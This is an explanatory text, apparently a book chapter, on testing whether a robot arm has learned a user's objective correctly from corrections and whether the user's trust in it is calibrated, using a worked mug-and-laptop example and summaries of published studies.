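The satisfied user has confirmed only one choice on one desk. A robot that completes the task may still be ignoring something the user cares about. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour. It reports that, across the benchmarks that score safety separately from success, robots that complete more tasks are not safer.

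Users' ratings can also fail to reflect a real improvement. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), the arm that discounts pushes it can't explain had lower regret when a feature was missing, but people's ratings of whether it had done the task the way they wanted did not differ significantly.

### Three ways to measure the error

The most direct measure is the distance between the learned weights and the true ones, which *I Know What You Meant* (2020) uses. For the mug arm it is 0.3, because only the height weight is wrong, by that amount. But the distance can mislead, because only the ratio between the weights affects which path the arm chooses. An arm with weights of −1.0 and −0.8, double the true ones, would make every choice the user would make, yet its distance is 0.64. Losey and colleagues instead used the dot product, which is the sum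 of each learned weight times the matching true weight. If a tester first scales both sets of weights to length 1, the doubled weights score 1, the maximum, and the mug arm's weights score 0.89.

Regret measures how much the error matters, which neither number does. The arm's regret is 0 when it chooses between P and R, but 0.07 when it chooses between P and Q, about a third of the difference between the best and worst paths in the table. A tiny change in a weight can change the choice between P and Q. The arm would choose P with a height weight of −0.17 and Q with −0.16.

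The third measure is agreement on rankings. The user ranks the paths P, Q, R and the arm ranks them Q, P, R, so they agree on the order of two of the three pairs. Kendall's τ, which the scout experiment applied to goals, is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Ranking the paths is a stricter test than ranking the features, on which the arm gets a perfect 1.

| Measure | Result for the mug arm | What the tester has to know |
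|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights | 0.30 | The true weights |
| Regret | 0 with P and R, 0.07 with P and Q | The true score of each path |
| Agreement on rankings | 0.33 for P, Q and R | How the user ranks the paths |

Researchers can therefore measure weight error and regret only in experiments. Hoegerman and Losey (2023) could report both in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* because they showed their ten participants the trajectory to teach, which fixed the true objective in advance. At home, nobody can write down the true weights, but a user can usually say which of two paths is better.

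### Choosing scenes that can expose the error

All the measures except weight error depend on which paths the tester includes. If every path on the list were equally high, the arm would rank them all correctly.

We can calculate which desks would reveal the mug arm's error. Let *c* be the amount by which a higher path reduces closeness, and *h* the height it adds. The arm takes the higher path when *c*/*h* is above 0.2, but the user wants it only when *c*/*h* is above 0.8, so the error shows only on desks where the ratio is between 0.2 and 0.8. For P and Q, the ratio is 0.33. If one desk in ten offers such a choice, a test on ten random desks has a 35% chance of including no such desk.

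A tester who doesn't know the user's weights can still look for this kind of error. They can show the user a series of desks on which the higher path gains more and more distance from the laptop, and note where the user switches from the lower path to the higher one. The arm should switch at about the same point. In this example, the user would switch at a ratio of 0.8 and the arm at 0.2. The user's answers will be least reliable near their switching point, but mistakes there matter least.

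Unlike examples chosen to inform the user, such scenes are meant to find a disagreement that the tester can't yet locate. They should also vary things that the arm may not measure, such as whether the mug has a lid or a tablet replaces the laptop, because a test that varies only closeness and height can't reveal that the arm has no feature for tilt.

### Building a short test with a guarantee

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, asked how few questions are enough to verify a robot's alignment. They wanted a test that a person could write once and give to any robot, like a driving test. They call a robot exactly aligned in an environment if its behaviour is the best possible under the human's objective from every starting point. It is aligned to within ε if its regret is never more than ε.

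When the human's objective is known, the test is built as follows:

1. Work out the best action in every situation, and compare it with each worse action.
2. For each comparison, subtract the feature totals that follow from the worse action from those that follow from the best one.
3. Turn each difference into a condition: the robot's weights, applied to that difference, must give a positive number.
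4. Remove every condition that the others already imply.

Four comparisons show how this works for the mug. Let *a* be the size of the arm's penalty on closeness and *b* the size of its penalty on height.

| Choice | User's answer | Condition on the arm | Difference in the user's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| P or R | P | *a* > 0 | 0.20 |
| P or Q (saves 0.1 of closeness, adds 0.3 of height) | P | *b* > *a*/3 | 0.07 |
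| Stay low, or save 0.2 and add 0.3 | Stay low | *b* > 2*a*/3 | 0.02 |
| Stay low, or save 0.3 and add 0.3 | Go higher | *b* < *a* | 0.03 |

Any arm that meets the last two conditions also meets the first two, so two questions are enough to test all four. The mug arm, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1, fails the third condition, which requires *b* to be more than 0.33.

These two questions are strict because they concern paths that the user finds nearly equal. To allow for small errors, Brown and colleagues drop questions whose answers differ by less than ε. With ε at 0.05, only the first two questions remain. The mug arm still fails, because *b* would have to be more than 0.17 for it to pass.

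A robot that passes the exact test is guaranteed to choose only behaviour that is best under the human's objective, in the environment the test was written for. The tester can read the robot's weights, sample the scores it gives to situations, query its estimates of future reward, or ask which of two trajectories it prefers. A robot that fails might still behave correctly, for example if the human likes two actions equally and the robot would only take one of them.

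Watching what the robot does cannot give an exact guarantee that its learned objective is correct. A robot that acts at random could happen to give the right answer every time, and no finite number of observations rules this out. A robot arm whose objective weights were all zero might also take the right path, because all paths would score the same.

The guarantee also makes two assumptions that may not hold for a home robot. The first is that the human and robot share the same features and combine them in a weighted sum. Brown and colleagues defend this partly by citing methods that let a robot detect a missing feature and ask for it. If those methods fail to detect that tilt is missing, an arm could answer every question about laptops and height correctly and still spill the coffee. The second assumption is that the robot is rational, meaning that it always does what scores best under its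 own objective. An arm with perfect weights but a poor planner would pass a test of its preferences and then take a bad path.

### How well the short tests worked

In a small grid world with a goal, plain cells and water, two questions were enough to test the robot's objective: whether it preferred reaching the goal to wandering over plain cells, and whether it preferred crossing plain cells to crossing water. In larger sets of random grids, tests using the robots' weights or their answers to preference questions identified every misaligned robot.

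Brown and colleagues also tried three shortcuts for testing robots that reveal only their actions. Testing situations where a poor action would be especially harmful took by far the most questions, many of them redundant. The number of questions grew with the size of the grid even when the objective was no more complex. Following a few informative trajectories caught nearly every misaligned robot with fewer questions. For the mug arm, this suggests choosing desks that test different trade-offs rather than collecting many desks with an expensive laptop.

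The hardest case is the realistic one, in which the human can't state an objective either. For this case, the researchers built the test from people's choices between pairs of driving trajectories. With simulated people, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them used only six of the 100 questions the simulated person had answered. Collecting more than 50 answers brought little improvement.

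When the researchers supplied their own preferences in a pilot study, accuracy peaked at 72%. Even that figure is uncertain, because they judged whether a set of weights was aligned by looking at one trajectory it produced and accepted the weights if the trajectory "looked reasonable". They call this procedure "unjustified" because the weights might go wrong in situations the trajectory never reached. This is the same mistake as trusting a satisfied user who has seen only P and R.

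Brown and colleagues also prove that testing a rational robot in two specially built environments can verify its alignment, to within ε, in every environment with the same situations and the same objective. In each situation, the robot can stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst situation. The odds are slightly too poor to accept in one environment and slightly too good to refuse in the other. A robot that always declines the first gamble and always takes the second must value each situation about as the human does. The test is hard to apply in practice, though, because the tester needs the robot's choice in every situation and has to know the human's objective to set the odds.

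### Scoring an objective against a person's rankings

A pass or fail doesn't show whether an objective is nearly right. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a graded score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, the objective scores the same pairs, and the coefficient measures their agreement with a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties:

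coefficient = (A − D) / √((A + D + T₁) × (A + D + T₂))

A is the number of pairs on which the objective and the person agree, and D is the number on which they disagree. T₁ is the number of pairs that only the objective scores as equal, and T₂ is the number that only the person scores as equal.

In the paper's example, an objective for a self-driving car gives 10 points to a safe trip, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time scores 4 on average, so the objective ranks it above a parked car. Most people would rather leave the car parked. The objective orders the other five pairs correctly, which gives a coefficient of 0.67.

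The coefficient can be calculated without knowing the true objective, and multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change it. Its weakness is that it depends on which trajectories are chosen. The researchers recommend a varied set, and made theirs by running partly trained agents. In their small test world, coefficients based on 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with those based on 1,200. With 25 trajectories, the correlation was 0.93. A more complicated task may need more trajectories. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used the coefficient to discard poor objectives for a racing game. It predicted success reliably only once they had enough preferences.

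Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score helps people choose between objectives. Eleven practitioners of reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them, worked on a grid world where an agent must find food and water. They saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and repeatedly chose which of two reward functions better matched that ranking.

| Information shown | Chose the better reward function | Workload (1 to 7) |
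|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward functions, coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Both improvements in choice and both reductions in workload were significant. Participants also tended to finish sooner with the coefficient, but this difference was not significant, and the timings excluded the work of producing the ranking.

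The test was easier than the mug user's problem. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own scoring rule, so it contained no human mistakes. In 11 of the 12 pairs of reward functions, one led to almost complete failure, which is a much more obvious difference than the one between height weights of −0.1 and −0.4. The participants were also specialists who could read a reward function. The study doesn't show whether a robot's owner could rank paths reliably, or would know what to do about a score of 0.33.

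In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set the eight weights of an objective for landing a simulated spacecraft, instead of only choosing between two options. Agents trained on the resulting objectives landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioner had seen the coefficient, and 20% when the practitioner had not (p = 0.042). Practitioners who saw the coefficient also reported 30% less workload, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the study compared groups of six and five people.

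The researchers sensibly judged these objectives by landings, not by the coefficient, because participants had been adjusting the weights to raise the coefficient on a fixed set of pairs. The researchers later trained objectives to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. However, once a robot has learned from a set of rankings, a high score on the same rankings is no longer good evidence that it learned the right objective.

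### Testing a robot that is already in use

For a deployed robot, the user's judgement is the only available reference. Wan and colleagues consider human judgement the closest reference to the intended task, but note that researchers rarely report how often the human is wrong. They also note that agreement rates are often reported without a confidence interval and may not hold for a different kind of robot run. The following procedure is meant to address these problems. It combines published ideas, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

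1. **Set scenes aside.** Before teaching starts, choose desks that the arm will not learn from. Take some at random from the places where it will work, to estimate how often it goes wrong. Design others around trade-offs, to find out where it goes wrong. Report the two sets separately, because a failure rate on difficult desks says little about an ordinary day.
2. **Ask before revealing.** Stop the arm from learning during the test. Show the user two paths in random order and ask which is better, without indicating which one the arm would take. This prevents the user from simply agreeing with the arm.
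3. **Repeat some questions.** Ask them again later, with the paths in the opposite order. If the user gives the same answer 90% of the time and mistakes are random, about 5% of individual answers are wrong. Even a perfect objective would then match only about 95% of the answers.
4. **Give the number of scenes.** If the arm makes no mistakes on 20 random desks, its true error rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).
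5. **Run some scenes on the real arm.** Wan and colleagues describe an automatic judge whose accuracy differed by eight percentage points between generated video and recordings of the same tasks. A user may likewise judge height differently on a screen.
6. **Use new scenes after more teaching.** If the arm learns from its failures, those scenes can show whether it later forgets the lesson, but they can't show whether the lesson carries over.

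Repeating a question catches careless answers but not consistent mistakes. For example, a user who always misjudges height from a certain camera angle will give the same wrong answer each time.

The sixth step can also compare the arm's improvement on the desks used for teaching with its improvement on fresh ones. This comparison is adapted from a measure that Wan and colleagues propose for robots trained against an automatic judge. Suppose more teaching raises the arm's agreement with the user from 60% to 95% on the teaching desks, but only from 60% to 67% on fresh ones. The gains are 35 and 7 points, so a fifth of the improvement carried over.

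User corrections continue to test the learned objective once the arm is working. The arm takes the path its objective ranks highest, so a deliberate correction usually means the user ranks another path higher. The arm should record both paths and the scene before it learns from the correction, while the disagreement still counts as a test of the old objective.

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* treats successive pushes as connected, so three pushes to fix one path should count as one disagreement. Bobu and colleagues' confidence estimate can separate pushes that suggest a wrong weight from those that suggest a missing feature. The number of disagreements should be divided by the number of trips the user watched, because the lack of a correction on an unwatched trip doesn't show that the arm moved correctly. If the user watched 30 of the last 100 trips and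 corrected the arm on six, the best estimate of its error rate is 20%, not 6%. If the rate rises after the arm moves to a new desk, the arm should be tested again with scenes from that desk.

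## Judging whether the user's trust is warranted

After several trips on which the mug stayed low and clear of the laptop, the user will probably trust the arm. That trust is warranted on most desks. But the arm has a height weight of −0.1 instead of −0.4, so it will lift the mug on some desks where the user would rather keep it low. Calibrated trust would be low on those desks and high on the rest. Overtrust means expecting a robot to do what the user wants when it won't, and undertrust means doubting a robot that will. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) calls the goal "justified trust", which requires that the robot is actually capable and that the user has enough information to understand its behaviour.

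A higher trust score is therefore not a success in itself, because an accurate report of the arm's mistake should lower trust.

Trust ratings can also rise for reasons unrelated to the robot's performance. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students search for cubes with a robotic dog. In some conditions the dog followed them around and did a "happy dance" when they found a useful cube. People whose dog was attentive but searched badly reported about as much trust in its abilities as people whose dog searched well. Asking for confirmation is also a kind of attention, so it might raise trust whatever the user answers.

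Trust also does not always fall when a robot keeps making mistakes. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), trust in a bathing robot dropped when its errors began, then returned almost to its starting level while the errors continued. The cause of the recovery is unclear, though people may have considered the errors minor.

### What each measure misses

Questionnaires are easy to run and repeat, but most ask about the robot in general. A user who answers "fairly reliable" may or may not know which desks to worry about. Some questionnaires also combine different kinds of trust, so a robot can score higher for being pleasant even if its user doubts its competence. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends relying more on behaviour than on stated attitudes, and measuring how accurately people judge a robot's abilities over repeated interactions.

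The obvious behaviour to measure is reliance, or whether people let the robot act or follow its advice. But people may follow advice they don't trust because they would have done the same thing anyway. Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, include this in their model of a person who receives recommendations:

P(follows the recommendation) = t + (1 − t) × q

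Here t is the person's trust, from 0 to 1, and q is the chance that they would choose the recommended action on their own. Someone with trust of 0.2 who already agrees with the robot 90% of the time will follow 92% of its recommendations, and so will someone with trust of 0.8 who agrees 60% of the time. To tell them apart, a tester has to ask each person what they would do, and only then show them the recommendation.

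Reliance also depends on the stakes. A user who is 95% sure the arm will do the task correctly may still stay to watch if the laptop is expensive, while a user who is only 60% sure may walk away if the mug is empty.

Intervention rates have the opposite problem, because a low rate can look like trust when the user isn't watching or has given up. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which an incompetent robot lowered people's trust in their own teaching as well as in the robot. In a study by Hayes and colleagues, four of the 11 people who taught a robot a dance partly blamed their own demonstrations for its failures. Such people might keep trusting a robot that learns badly.

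Users may correct a robot more often for reasons other than low trust. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, report that people decide how to teach based on the robot's recent performance and overall progress as well as their trust in it. It helps to record how closely users monitor the robot too. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) lists monitoring, along with intervening and overriding, as behaviour that changes with reliance. For example, a user who watches every trip without touching the arm relies on it differently from one who leaves the room.

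### Does adopting the user's objective raise trust?

Bhat and colleagues tested whether people trust a robot more when it adopts their priorities. Participants guided a soldier through 40 sites in a simulated town, some of which hid gunmen. At each site, a drone estimated the chance of a threat, and an intelligent agent, which the researchers call the robot, recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the armoured robot took about 15 seconds, but meeting a gunman without it took away 5 points of health. Unlike the participants, the agent had prior information about the threats.

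The objective has two features, with weights that add up to 1:

score = −w × health lost − (1 − w) × time lost

A cautious participant has a high w. The agent could estimate w from the participant's choices, since someone who sends in the armoured robot even when a threat is unlikely probably cares more about health than time. Each participant completed three missions, one with each version of the agent:

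- **No learning.** The agent assumed that the participant shared its own fixed weights.
- **Learning without adopting.** It estimated the participant's weights and used them to predict their trust and behaviour, but it still made recommendations that suited its own weights.
- **Learning and adopting.** It made recommendations that suited the weights it had learned.

The researchers ran two experiments with students at the University of Michigan. In the first, with 30 people, the agent began with a good estimate of what people like them usually want, drawn from earlier data. In the second, with 24 people, it began by treating every value of w as equally likely.

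| Starting estimate | Measure | No learning | Learning without adopting | Learning and adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Good | Recommendations followed, of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Good | Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Good | Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| None | Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
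| None | Recommendations followed, of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| None | Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| None | Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When the agent had no good starting estimate, adopting the participant's weights significantly raised trust, agreement and the intention to rely on the agent, compared with either alternative. People also felt less frustrated and thought they had performed better. Their actual performance, measured as health and time remaining weighted by their stated priorities, did not differ significantly. With only 24 people and widely varying scores, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

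With a good starting estimate, the three versions were nearly indistinguishable. The only significant difference was that people intended to rely less on the agent that adopted their weights than on the one that didn't learn (p = 0.012). Bhat and colleagues suggest that the learning agent's small adjustments made it seem less predictable. If so, telling people about the adjustments might have helped, but nobody tested this.

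Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, report on the same 24 people, so the chapter doesn't replicate the result, but it does explain why performance hardly changed. Participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves, and they made similar choices whichever agent they had. The agent that adopted their weights changed its advice to match those choices. Much of the increase in "recommendations followed" may therefore reflect a higher q in the formula above, rather than people deferring to the agent more.

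The extra trust was probably warranted in the sense used here, because the agent more often recommended what its user wanted. But neither paper compares each person's trust with how accurately the agent had learned their weights, so the results can't show whether people noticed when the agent was wrong.

The chapter adds a simulation in which mismatched priorities damaged trust mainly when threats were common. In safer towns, people could trust an agent with quite different priorities. The simulated people judged the agent by results, gaining trust when its recommendation turned out at least as well as the alternative and losing it otherwise:

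expected trust = (a + s × successes) / (a + s × successes + b + f × failures)

The constants a and b set the person's initial trust, while s and f set how much each success and failure counts. For the mug arm, with a = b = 2, s = 1 and f = 2, trust rises from 0.5 to 0.86 after ten good trips. But if height made no difference on any of the desks in those trips, the user has learned nothing about the arm's mistake. Trust in the model can also be unfairly low. When the simulated person and the agent were both extremely cautious, trust was low in safe towns because sensible precautions usually turned out to be unnecessary.

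### Did the agent say what it had learned?

Neither paper describes showing participants the learned weights. Participants saw the threat level, the average search times with and without the armoured robot, and the recommendation. After each site, they rated their trust while viewing what had happened there. The chapter says the researchers did not tell participants which version they were using.

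The experiments therefore test the effect of an agent learning and acting on a user's priorities, but not of reporting them. Participants could notice the learning only through the agent's advice. The scout experiment instead kept the learning method the same and varied the explanations, and it found no difference in trust. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but Bhat's results can't show that robot feedback raises trust.

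### Restoring trust after a mistake

A robot that learns from corrections will make mistakes, and users have to decide how much to trust it again afterwards. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tracked the trust of 30 university students as a robot succeeded, failed and apologised. The four-legged robot delivered foam bricks in one task and counted them in the other. The researchers scripted its failures, and after each one it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

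| Average trust (0 to 100) | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Share of the loss recovered | 44% | 38% |

The robot's apology for the failed delivery restored ratings of its warmth to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence reached only the low 60s. This seems reasonable, since an apology is not evidence that the robot will do better. After one failure, 90% of participants would give the robot another chance at a similar task, but after two only 63% would.

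Every condition included an apology, so some of the recovery in trust might have happened without one. Several participants with negative attitudes towards robots said that on a busy construction site they would prefer immediate action to an apology, and this group's trust fell further after the first apology. The group had only five people, so these results are useful feedback on the design but not reliable evidence of a difference between kinds of users.

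In *Repairing Human Trust by Promptly Correcting Robot Mistakes*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2021) showed 252 online participants short videos of a simulated arm making a mistake, such as reaching for the wrong area. Participants described the problem, then watched the arm correct itself. On a five-point scale, average trust rose from between 1.3 and 1.6 to about 4.2.

Luo and colleagues put the recovery at 73% of the initial level, but they set that level themselves instead of measuring it, so the figure isn't comparable with Naderi's 44%. The tutorial also suggested the two lowest ratings as answers, which may have exaggerated the initial distrust. More importantly, every correction in the videos succeeded, while the underlying method avoided failure only 67% of the time. People who rated their trust at 4.2 had no way of knowing about the failures.

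*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) reports a more direct comparison. In the study, 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that sometimes froze, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. After a mistake, the robot either ignored it, apologised vaguely and left any repair to the person, or named the fault and apologised. In the last case, it also fixed the mistake if it had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up. For those two faults, both kinds of apology led to significantly more trust than ignoring the mistake, but the full response did not lead to significantly more trust than the vague apology. Visible correction may still be better, but this study doesn't establish that.

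Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite work by Lane and others in which robots that fixed mistakes without asking permission restored more trust than robots that waited for approval. This complicates the case for a confirmation step. A repair that puts a puzzle piece in the right place needs no approval, but an arm that silently changes its weights after a complaint may earn trust while learning something else the user doesn't want. In *REX* (2024), an online study of robots that repaired failures and explained themselves, explanations mattered because the robot chose its repairs without the user's knowledge. A sensible compromise, also suggested for contradictory corrections, is for the robot to fix the current trip at once and ask before changing later ones.

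### How confirmation can distort trust

When the user confirms that the arm should keep away from the laptop, the exchange feels like a successful test, even though it doesn't cover height. If the user then becomes more confident in the arm in general, the confirmation has caused overtrust without anyone lying.

Fluent language makes unwarranted trust more likely. Mazzola and colleagues warn that explanations written by language models can be convincing even when they don't reflect the robot's actual reasoning. Chi and Malle (2024) report in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners* that teaching may also build trust by itself. People already tend to assume a robot is learning when it merely looks attentive, and a well-phrased summary strengthens that impression.

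Mentioning the higher path as well would reduce this risk, though a designer might worry that such warnings will put people off. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* that descriptions of likely failures didn't make people more comfortable with the robot, but most participants rated them as useful.

Confirmation can also make users trust a robot too little. In the stacking task described earlier, people never deployed the robot whose questions hid how much it had learned. A robot that asks about every small uncertainty may have the same effect.

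The arm should therefore state what it has already learned before it asks a question: "I'll keep away from the laptop either way. How high may I lift the mug?" It should also say when it has no more questions, because the user may otherwise take the last one as a sign that it is still unsure. Adding detail does not reliably raise trust, since in the comparison of screens and speech only a sparse display raised it significantly, and only in one task.

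### A test for calibration

To check whether the user's trust is calibrated, a tester needs scenes where the robot is right and scenes where it is wrong. The test of the learned objective provides both, because it records which path the user prefers on each desk and which path the arm would take. The procedure below uses those results.

1. Choose ten desks where the arm would take the path the user prefers and ten where it wouldn't. Mix them, and don't tell the user how many there are of each.
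2. Show the user both paths on each desk and ask which one the arm will take.
3. Ask for the chance, as a percentage, that the arm will do what the user wants.
4. Ask whether the user would leave the arm to do the job alone. If possible, make the choice real, with a mug of water and something cheap in place of the laptop.
5. Keep the arm's choices hidden until the end, so that the user doesn't learn from the test.

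The next step is to compare the user's answers for the two kinds of desk. For example, three users might give these average percentages, with each user giving the same answer for every desk of a given kind.

| User | Trust where the arm is right | Trust where it is wrong | Overall average | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 80% | 85% | 0.33 |
| Ben | 40% | 30% | 35% | 0.23 |
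| Chloe | 90% | 30% | 60% | 0.05 |

Ana would probably rate the arm highest on a questionnaire, but she would leave it unsupervised on the desks where it goes wrong. Ben would waste time supervising it everywhere, and only Chloe knows when to watch it. The last column shows the squared difference between each stated chance and the outcome, which is 1 if the arm did what the user wanted and 0 if not. Someone with no idea who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than Ana's score.

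The squared error depends on the mix of desks. If the arm goes wrong on only one desk in ten, Ana's optimism is usually right, so her error falls to 0.07. Ben's rises to 0.33, and Chloe's is 0.02. The tester should report trust separately for the two kinds of desk, because the gap in trust between them doesn't depend on how many of each there are.

The answers to the second step help explain a poor result. If Ana expects the arm to keep the mug low on every desk, she doesn't know about the height weight, and the arm needs to explain it better. If she correctly predicts the high path but still says the arm will do what she wants, she may have changed her mind about height, and the tester should check her preferences again.

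Sheidlower and colleagues ran a similar test of prediction with robots that did not learn from corrections. They analysed answers from 101 people, who rated their confidence before watching a video of a robot attempting a kitchen task. When people saw what the researchers presented as the robot's own estimate of its success rate, they predicted 61.9% of outcomes correctly, significantly better than without the estimate. But the robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate.

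The researchers counted neutral answers as predictions of failure, which probably lowered the score. When people reported the highest confidence, the average estimated success rate was only about 76%. This might indicate overtrust, or people might "strongly agree" that they are confident at 76%. Asking for a definite prediction and a percentage avoids both problems.

A designer can use the same test to judge robot feedback. Half the users would hear only a tone after each correction, and the other half would also hear which weights had changed. Good feedback should lower trust on the desks where the arm is wrong and leave it high on the others. Feedback that raises trust on both kinds of desk is persuasive but doesn't help users tell where the arm is wrong.

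*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* suggests reducing overtrust by revealing the conditions in which a robot may fail, and undertrust by demonstrating what it can do. It also proposes structured first sessions in which users experience a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. To reduce Ana's overtrust, the arm could simulate a trip on one of the desks where it lifts the mug. To reduce Ben's undertrust, it could show him several trips in which it keeps the mug low.

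Once someone corrects the height weight, the arm will act correctly on all 20 desks and Chloe's answers will be out of date. If the arm doesn't tell her what changed, she may keep supervising it on ten desks where that is no longer necessary.
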